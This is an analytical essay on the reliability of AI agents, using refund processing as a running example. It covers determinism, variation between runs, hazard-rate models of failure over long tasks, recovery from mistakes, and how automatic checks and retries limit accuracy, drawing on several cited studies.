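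Temperature zero can also make a model worse. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, a drop that Bjarnason and colleagues attribute to the loss of exploration. Devstral 2 scored nearly the same at both settings (63.5% and 63.8%), so a company has to measure the effect on its own model.

### A repeatable model repeats its mistakes

Suppose an agent gets each kind of refund request right in nine runs out of ten. If an engineer fixes the seed for each kind, the agent will repeat the same run every time it gets a request of that kind. That run has a 10% chance of being a bad one, so the expected share of wrong refunds is still 10%. But each kind of request now either always succeeds or always fails, so pass@k and pass^k both equal pass@1. The outcome-consistency formula that Rabanser and colleagues use would give the agent a perfect score, even though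 its expected error rate hasn't changed.

Freezing a real agent's random draws could change its scores a lot. In another set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in a single run, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. Freezing its draws would probably bring all three figures to about 34.4%. A buyer who looked only at the share solved in all five runs would think the agent had become more than twice as good.

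Removing the randomness also makes errors happen together. Suppose 100 customers press the same button on a returns form, which sends the agent identical text each time. If the agent handles that text correctly 90% of the time and the runs are independent, about ten customers get the wrong refund. If the agent is deterministic, the average is still ten, but there is a 90% chance that no customer gets the wrong refund and a 10% chance that all 100 do.

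An advantage of this arrangement is that a single test of that button would show whether the agent gets it right, and the result would hold for every later customer until someone changed the model, the software or the hardware. If a form allowed only 500 different requests, a company could test all of them once and correct or block the failures. Determinism could make unattended use safe for inputs this limited, but the company could then also store the 500 correct answers and do without the model.

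Determinism guarantees the same answer only for identical text, and customers who write in their own words hardly ever send the same text twice. Even two identical complaints contain different names, dates and order numbers. A cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short code, is deterministic, yet changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code. Language models are much less erratic than that, but they are sensitive to wording. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues that found large swings from superficial changes in prompt format. In the Princeton tests, several agents lost accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions, even though the agents ran at temperature zero where the model allowed it. A company that tests one wording of a request therefore can't assume that other wordings are safe.

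Removing the randomness mainly lets engineers replay a failure. If a random agent pays out ten times the right amount in one run out of 1,000, an engineer may need about 1,000 attempts to see the fault again. With a deterministic agent, one attempt is enough. The engineer can then remove a sentence from the instructions, run the agent again, and know that any difference comes from that change. An auditor can confirm that a recorded answer came from the stated model and input. Replay also lets people find out what the agent would have done in slightly different circumstances, which an ordinary log can't show.

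But replaying an agent's run takes more than a deterministic model. The order database may have changed since the failure, or a payment service may respond more slowly. The company has to record every tool result and feed the same results back to the model. Otherwise the second run will differ from the first as soon as a tool returns a different result.

LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Thinking Machines Lab found another use for determinism in reinforcement learning, where one program generates a model's attempts and another updates the model from them. Small numerical differences between the two programs can disrupt training. In the lab's experiment, training collapsed partway through when these differences were left uncorrected. It went smoothly when both programs produced identical numbers, and also when the lab applied a standard statistical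 correction.

If every setting is fixed, including the seed, a second run repeats the first and gives no new information. Voting across runs then cannot correct errors, and no disagreement between runs can flag a case for an employee to check. A company can avoid this by running the agent with several known seeds. Seeds 1, 2 and 3 give it three different attempts to compare, and an engineer can still replay any of them exactly. The best use of deterministic software is probably to make the random choices repeatable while keeping them.

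### How much identical runs differ

An agent's steps can vary a lot without affecting the result. Yagubyan gave six models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. Each model did each task ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for 1,140 runs in total. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

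Yagubyan scored the similarity of two runs by counting how many tools one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one run's list of tools into the other's, dividing by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from one. If one run used three tools in order and another skipped the second, their similarity would be 0.67. Similarity averaged 0.87. A separate score measured how far the runs gave the tools the same inputs, such as search terms and dates, and averaged 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word. Agents tended to use the same tools in the same order but vary the inputs and the wording of the final message.

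Runs were correct 90.2% of the time where the sequence of tools was most stable, compared with 61.2% where it was least stable. The consistency of the inputs was not significantly related to correctness. Yagubyan concludes that variation in the inputs is harmless and that a company could monitor an agent by watching its sequence of tools. About 60% of the first differences between runs appeared within the first two steps, so an early check would catch many of them.

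That advice suits some jobs better than others. Different inputs to the same tool may be harmless, as when searches for "Alice" and "alice" find the same person, or serious, as when one run refunds $54.04 and another $540.40. A monitor that checked only the sequence of tools would miss the most common safety violation in the Princeton tests, a wrong amount of money. The result also doesn't prove that instability causes errors. Ambiguous requests produced less stable runs, and a hard or unclear task could lower both consistency and accuracy. Even in the stable group, nearly one run in ten failed.

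A steady average can hide a lot of instability in individual tasks. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on the same 32 sessions with simulated users. The agent's overall quality score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But half of the sessions passed the automatic checks in some runs and failed them in others. The overall score stayed steady because successes on some sessions offset failures on others. Some of the variation may have come from the simulated users, which were also language models.

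*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on planning problems such as routing deliveries and drawing up staff rosters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each of 107 tasks three times. It solved 56.3% of the easy tasks at least once (pass@3) and 21.9% all three times (pass^3).

| Agent and tasks | Runs per task | Passed every run | Passed some runs | Passed no run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
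| GLM-5.1, 32 coding sessions | 5 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 32 easy planning tasks | 3 | 22% | 34% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 41 medium planning tasks | 3 | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 34 hard planning tasks | 3 | 3% | 29% | 68% |

A success on a hard task gives a buyer much less reason to expect consistent success than one on an easy task, even though the share of tasks with mixed results is about the same. In three runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 easy tasks at least once and seven of those every time. It solved 11 hard tasks at least once but only one every time. It got the same result in all three runs on 71% of the hard tasks and 66% of the easy ones, but on the hard tasks that result was almost always a failure.

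Some of the mixed results may exaggerate the differences between runs. A plan passed only if it broke none of the fixed rules and scored above 0.4 for quality, on a scale where matching the reference solution earns 0.5. One plan could therefore pass and another fail even if they were nearly equal in quality.

### Whether stronger models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy, but an October 2026 study of fault diagnosis suggests that a stronger model can be much more consistent. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the records of 90 web service failures and asked which component had caused each one. They ran GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol three times each in two set-ups. In one, the model queried the data, and in the other, it worked through the coding agent Codex.

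Average accuracy rose from about 69% with Luna to 84% with Sol in one set-up and 87% in the other, mostly because Sol nearly always solved the cases that Luna solved only sometimes. The share of cases solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points. With Codex, Luna's three runs scored 62%, 69% and 76%, while Sol's scored between 86.7% and 87.8%.

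A sceptic could say that this has to happen as accuracy approaches 100%, because an agent that is always right is always consistent. Simple probability shows how much of the change this explains. If every case had the same chance p of success, the share with mixed results over three runs would be

$$1-p^3-(1-p)^3=3p(1-p)$$

The formula gives about 64% at Luna's accuracy and between 34% and 40% at Sol's. The measured shares are lower because some cases are easier than others. But Luna's measured share is about half the formula's figure and Sol's is only about a fifth, so Sol is more consistent than its higher accuracy alone would make it.

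The formula also suggests how both studies could be right. The share of mixed results is 48% when p is 20%, 75% when p is 50%, and 48% again when p is 80%. An agent that improves from 20% to 80%, roughly the range of accuracy among the Princeton agents, could end up no more consistent than it started. Agents become more consistent than that as they get most tasks right nearly every time. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the formula is only a rough guide.

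Bi and colleagues compared two models on 90 cases from one kind of work, with only three runs each. Both models date from 2026, so the comparison doesn't measure progress over time as the Princeton study does. The comparison is good evidence that low consistency is not a permanent feature of language models, but it gives only weak support for expecting consistency to improve as much at a refund desk.

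Sol's remaining errors are also harder to find by running it again. The published figures imply that roughly 60% to 85% of its wrong answers come from cases it failed in all three runs, compared with about half for Luna. The answer key may be wrong in a few of these cases. In the rest, another run would rarely produce the right answer, and if Sol's wrong answers matched, comparing them would not reveal the error.

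## Do errors compound as a task gets longer?

The case for human review started from a calculation that assumes every step has the same risk of error and the agent never corrects a mistake. Real agents may do better than this predicts, because they may be fairly unlikely to fail once they have finished the hard part of a task. They may also do worse, because one mistake can lead to others.

The *hazard rate* is the chance that a run fails at the next moment, given that it has not failed so far. If $\lambda_t$ is the hazard at step t, the chance of getting through N steps is

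$$S_N=\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-\lambda_t)$$

This holds for any agent and any task. The simpler $p^N$ also assumes that the hazard is constant, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

### A constant hazard

The best-known data on task length come from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its researchers estimate how long a human expert takes to do each task, then fit a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. Task length is measured in human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a two-hour task.

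A simpler curve fitted METR's early data about as well, according to Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

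$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

where h, the half-life, is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

On this model, even an agent with a long half-life is highly reliable only on short tasks. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes, and 99.9% of the time on tasks of about 83 seconds. The 50% horizon was doubling every seven months at the time, so Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With a shorter doubling time, the gap would be proportionally smaller.

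Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. He called his results only suggestive and had not formally compared the two curves.

Human success rates did not fit the constant-hazard model. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Ord calculated that a constant hazard would give 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct figure is about 0.4%. Human success rates therefore exceeded the model's prediction by much more than he thought.

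### Why Ord changed his mind

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard for AI agents too. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which has one more parameter, k:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. A better fit alone would not have convinced Ord, because a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but k was significantly below 1 for every model. Most values were around 0.6 and had changed little as models improved, while the human value was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point of a task, but it fell in much the same way as in older models.

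The table applies the formula to three agents with the same 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (typical AI agent) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min | 45 min |
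| 99% horizon | 14 min | 50 seconds | under 1 second |

All three agents fail on half of the 16-hour tasks. If the hazard falls over time, more of those failures come early, so the agent does worse on short tasks. Runs that get through the early part then face a lower hazard, so the agent does better on very long tasks.

Ord's revised view therefore implies that agents fail less often on long projects than a constant hazard would predict, but more often on short jobs such as refunds, which would each take an employee a few minutes. On a five-minute task, the agent with a constant hazard fails about 0.4% of the time and the one with k = 0.6 about 2.9%. At 10,000 refunds a day, the first would get about 36 wrong and the second about 290. These figures assume that METR's results carry over to refunds, which is doubtful because its tasks were mostly technical.

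The under-one-second figure for people is absurd, which shows that these curves are unreliable far from the 50% mark. Ord notes that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, yet the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. He slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

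The analysis can't directly show what happens "as a task goes on", because it doesn't record when each run went wrong. It compares success on short and long tasks, and treats a one-hour task as if it were the first hour of a longer one. Ord had already pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall when it is constant within every task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. About 28% of all runs fail in the first hour. By the tenth hour, nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, and only about 7% of them fail per hour, even though the hazard within each task hasn't changed. A falling hazard in METR's data may therefore reflect differences between tasks rather than changes during a run.

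### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on its original set of tasks offer a quick check on the constant hazard. The 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant hazard predicts

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32$$

which would put the 80% horizon at about an hour and a half. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 that Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

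Each ratio compares two horizons read off the same fitted curve, so it depends only on the curve's slope and is not a direct measurement. An unexpected success on a ten-hour task flattens the curve and lowers the ratio, even if the agent does no worse on half-hour tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The figures for Opus 4.5 imply a slope of about 0.4.

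The choice of curve explains only part of the gap, though. A logistic curve with the same height and steepness as the constant-hazard curve at the 50% mark would give a ratio of 0.37, far from 0.09. The data for Opus 4.5 are therefore evidence against a constant hazard. They are also hard to explain with the Weibull model, which predicts a ratio of 0.15 when k is 0.6. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a value of k closer to that of humans, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to that of other AI agents. Ord suspects noise, because there is little data on any single model.

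METR's current tasks can't reliably measure the horizons of newer models. METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 5 hours with a constant hazard, but about an hour and a half if the ratio between the two horizons were the same as for Opus 4.5. The original tasks also had features that made them easier for an agent than much real work. Ord lists automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents and few limits on resources.

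### Small gains in accuracy, much longer tasks

The formula that LeCun uses to argue that language models are doomed can also support optimism. If every step succeeds with probability p and the agent never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this to show that tests of single steps can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on such a test, but it doubles the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing, from about 69 to 138. Each further doubling takes a smaller gain. Going from 128 steps to 256, for example, takes a rise from 99.46% to 99.73%. Exponential growth in METR's time horizons is therefore compatible with shrinking gains in accuracy per step.

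The researchers then measured whether p stays the same. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, because the list and the order of the words were in the prompt. The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

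All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best open model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models went longer without a mistake, even compared with smaller models that were nearly perfect on the first turn. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

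### When a model sees its own mistakes

Accuracy could have fallen because the text was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and chose how many were wrong. If length were the only cause, the share of wrong answers would not affect accuracy.

The more wrong answers the researchers inserted into a model's history, the less accurate the model became. Length alone also did some harm to the smaller models, which were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with a fully correct history. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue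 text in the way it has begun, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may also have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. For models without reasoning, removing earlier turns helped, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

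Reasoning also let models do many more additions in a single answer. GPT-5 could do 2,176 steps with a success rate of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error per 10,000 steps. These models are more than a year old, and adding numbers from a list is much simpler than most work. The researchers say that doing well on this test is necessary but not sufficient for doing long real tasks. They also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including GAIA.

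Self-conditioning and Hamilton's falling hazard are less contradictory than they seem. If a task fails at the first mistake, later mistakes don't change the outcome. Self-conditioning matters when an agent could still recover, because a model is less likely to recover when its context contains its own errors. The million-step experiment avoided this problem by starting every call without the reasoning of earlier calls.

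The same effect could make a second attempt worse than the first. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent that has to make T tool calls in a row. Each call fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$ on a clean start, but with a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$ if the record of a failed attempt is still in the model's text. The two success rates are

$$p_0=(1-\varepsilon_0)^T \qquad\qquad p_1=(1-\varepsilon_1)^T$$

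Suppose an agent must make ten correct calls to process a refund, and each call has a 2% chance of error. Its first attempt succeeds 82% of the time. If that attempt fails and leaving it in the agent's context raises the error rate to 8% per call, a retry succeeds only 43% of the time. Clearing the context before the retry would bring the success rate back to 82%. These error rates are invented for illustration, and an agent may also learn something useful from seeing what went wrong.

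### Two studies of longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim in *Beyond pass@1* that success falls faster with task length than a constant hazard would predict. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. They classed the tasks by how long a human would take as short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) or very long (more than 2 hours).

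For their claim about decay, they assumed that a long task is about four times as long as a short one, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of $p_{\text{short}}^4$ on long tasks. They give two examples of success rates below the prediction, one of them on medium tasks. The table compares the predicted and observed rates for all ten models, and extends the comparison to very long tasks by assuming these are twice as long as long tasks.

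| Model | Short, measured | Long, predicted | Long, measured | Very long, predicted | Very long, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% | 55.5% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% | 60.4% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% | 60.4% | 82.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% | 65.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% | 18.2% | 51.5% |
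| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% | 8.7% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% | 9.7% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% | 10.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 8.1% |

Eight of the ten models beat the prediction on long tasks, and all ten beat it on very long ones. Some of the margins are within the statistical noise, but average success is also higher than predicted, at 50.5% against 45.6% on long tasks and 52.1% against 29.0% on very long ones. The claim fits the medium tasks better, where six models fall below $p_{\text{short}}^2$. Success therefore drops quickly at first and then levels off, which is roughly the pattern that either a falling hazard or a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce.

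Khanal and colleagues attribute their supposed faster decay to errors coming in clusters, since a confused agent stays confused. But for a given average error rate, clustering makes flawless runs more common. If each of ten steps independently has a 10% chance of failing, 35% of runs are flawless, whereas if the same number of errors all fall in one run out of ten, 90% are.

Their other results suggest that human working time is a poor measure of task length for an agent. Some documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes to process need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take a person as long need 15 to 25. Between short and very long tasks, the average share of each task completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for documents. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. Errors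 that built up over many steps would not explain failures this early. It seems more likely that the longer tasks were harder from the beginning.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) avoids this difficulty by counting steps. Nine models worked through artificial tasks, such as keeping account balances up to date or using a tool to follow a hidden chain of links, in 10,664 runs. A curve with constant risk per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it was compared only with a straight line and a sudden drop, not with a Weibull curve. On the hidden chain, seven of the nine models succeeded every time over two steps, but none succeeded more than 33% of the time over 16. The models were old or small, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so these figures are no guide to current agents.

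Within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal describes this as a rising hazard, but the average includes steps that came after a run had already gone wrong. The drop shows that agents do badly after a mistake, not that a run without mistakes becomes riskier. Mittal's projections for real work are also unsound. They give a 42% success rate over eight steps, based on an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%.

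Studies differ on whether agents do better with less history. When Mittal shortened the history that models could see, success fell faster as tasks got longer, but Sinha and colleagues found that removing history helped. The two results are compatible if old text contains both mistakes and information the agent still needs, because the effect of deleting text then depends on which is lost. In tests by Khanal and colleagues, a notepad for keeping notes lowered the share of long tasks completed for six models and made little difference for the other four.

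No single curve describes all these results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks, and treats METR's trend as a measurement, not a law. For the refund desk, measuring success on refunds of different lengths is more sensible than extrapolating from one success rate.

### Catching a mistake before it does damage

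An agent's run can fail without a long series of new errors, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows with a case from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It made its mistakes early and never questioned its belief that Alex had received the message.

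*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 1,122 runs that contained a mistake. In 69.5% of them, the agent never recovered to solve the task, and in 38.5% it never noted the error in its reasoning. Faulty reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Many of the visible errors therefore probably resulted from an earlier bad plan. Language models made most of these judgments, and the researchers reported only categories on which two judges agreed reasonably well.

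Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs in full. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response completely removed the faulty information. The agent often changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. No person has yet checked Claude's readings. The sample contains only failures, so the study can't show how often agents successfully repair their mistakes.

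A small model shows how much repair could matter. At each step, a run is clean, contaminated or failed. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, when the agent makes a mistake. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, if the agent repairs the mistake, or fails for good with probability b. Otherwise it stays contaminated. Every run starts clean. If $c_t$ is the chance that it is clean after t steps, and $x_t$ the chance that it is contaminated, then

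$$c_{t+1}=(1-q)\,c_t+r\,x_t \qquad\qquad x_{t+1}=q\,c_t+(1-r-b)\,x_t$$

For the refund agent, contamination might be a misread order number, and permanent failure might be paying the wrong customer. Wang and colleagues set q to 3% and b to 5% as an illustration. The table adds two cases to theirs.

| Chance of a mistake (q) | Chance of repair (r) | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
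|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| 1.5% | 0% | 31% | 22% |
| 3% | 5% | 31% | 23% |
| 3% | 25% | 64% | 58% |

Giving an agent a 5% chance of repairing a mistake at each step helps about as much as halving the number of mistakes it makes. A 25% chance helps as much as cutting them by more than 80%.

The reason is that repair and damage are in a race. A contaminated run ends in failure rather than repair with probability b/(b + r), so if mistakes are rare, the long-run chance of failure per step is roughly

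$$q\times\frac{b}{b+r}$$

Halving either factor in the formula halves the failures, so repair has no special weight. But agents that recover from only about 30% of their first mistakes have a lot of room to improve. An agent that recovered from 90% would fail about a seventh as often with the same number of first mistakes. A company can also lower b, for instance by making the agent look up the order again before it pays, which gives the agent more time to find the mistake.

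In the first row of the table, more than half of the runs that have not failed after 100 steps are contaminated. Counting only crashes would miss these runs. If the agent stopped at that point and reported success, its records could be wrong without any sign of trouble.

Real runs have more than three states, and the chance of repair depends on what kind of mistake the agent made. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) builds a larger model of this type from an agent's logs, with a separate final state for success, and uses it to estimate the chance that a run succeeds before it fails. A contaminated run can be restarted from an earlier point, but Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failures. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

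## How accurate must an automatic check be?

An agent can fix a mistake only if something reveals it, and when no person reviews the work, that usually has to be an automatic check. The check can also be wrong, either by passing incorrect work (a *false accept*) or by rejecting correct work (a *false reject*). Even a check that rarely errs can let through a lot of incorrect work if most of the work it receives is incorrect.

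### How much accepted work is right

Let p be the chance that a piece of work is right, T the chance that the check accepts right work, and F the chance that it accepts wrong work, called the false-accept rate. Of everything the agent submits, a share pT is right and passes, and a share (1 − p)F is wrong and passes. The share of accepted work that is right is therefore

$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}$$

Suppose the check at the refund desk accepts 95% of right refunds and 5% of wrong ones. If the agent gets 90% of refunds right, then out of 1,000 refunds the check accepts 855 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so 99.4% of accepted refunds are right. If the agent gets only 30% right, the check accepts 285 right ones and 35 wrong ones, and the share falls to 89%. The check is equally accurate in both cases, but the weaker agent sends it seven times as many wrong refunds.

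The same formula is simpler as odds:

$$\frac{\text{right work accepted}}{\text{wrong work accepted}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{T}{F}$$

This check multiplies the odds that the work is right by 95/5, or 19, whatever the agent's accuracy. The table shows what share of accepted work is right for three false-accept rates, with T fixed at 95%.

| Agent's accuracy (p) | F = 5% | F = 1% | F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
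| 90% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 91.3% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 16.1% | 49.0% | 90.6% |

False rejects reduce the accuracy of accepted work less than false accepts do. If the check with an F of 5% accepted only half as many correct refunds, 98.8% of the refunds it accepted from the 90% agent would still be correct, but many more requests would need another attempt or an employee.

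Researchers use "false positive rate" for two numbers, so readers of published figures need to check which one is meant. Some researchers mean F, the share of wrong work that passes, and others mean the share of passing work that is wrong. For the check above, F is 5% with either agent, but 0.6% of accepted refunds are wrong with one agent and 11% with the other.

### Why trying again doesn't help

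A company might hope to make up for a weak agent by having it try again until the check accepts. Let s be the chance that any one attempt passes, which is the denominator of the first formula. The chance that attempt number k is the first to pass, and is right, is $(1-s)^{k-1}pT$. Adding this up over N attempts gives the chance of ending with an accepted, correct result:

$$\frac{pT}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

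As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the expression approaches pT/s, the share of accepted work that is right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calls this the precision ceiling and proves a more general version for attempts from several models. The agent that is right 30% of the time ends with a correct refund 28.5% of the time after one attempt, 76% after up to five and 87% after up to ten. It can never exceed 89%, because a wrong refund has the same 5% chance of passing on every attempt. More attempts leave fewer requests without an accepted refund, but they don't make an accepted refund more likely to be correct. The ceiling disappears only when F is zero, which Lean's kernel comes close to for proofs.

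Retrying works less well on real workloads than the formula for a single task suggests, because real workloads mix easy and hard tasks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes such a mix, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on short programming problems. The model is right 87% of the time on the easy problems, which make up about 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on the other 42%, which are hard. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. Retrying can therefore raise accuracy to at most about 96% on easy problems and 37% on hard ones. Most easy problems pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard ones.

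| Attempt | Problems still unsolved before it | Hard problems among these | Programs passing on this attempt that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | 99.5% | 38% |

With unlimited attempts, the share of problems with a right program rises from 56% to 72%, but the share with a wrong program that passed the tests rises from 11% to 28%. Another attempt is worthwhile only if the odds that a passing program is right exceed the harm from a wrong program divided by the benefit of a right one. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, at least 80% of passing programs must be right, so the company should stop after the first attempt. If it does ten times as much harm, the company shouldn't use the model at all, even if computing is free.

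Stroebl and colleagues also tested this with real programs. They accepted programs that passed the few tests given for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They then used HumanEval+, which adds many hidden tests for the same problems, to find out which accepted programs were right. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per problem. When the harm of accepting a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of accepting a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they tried, because their accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

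The wrong programs that passed were often nearly right. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list. The poor results came mainly from the problems with the weakest tests, so a company in this position should probably improve those tests before paying for more attempts.

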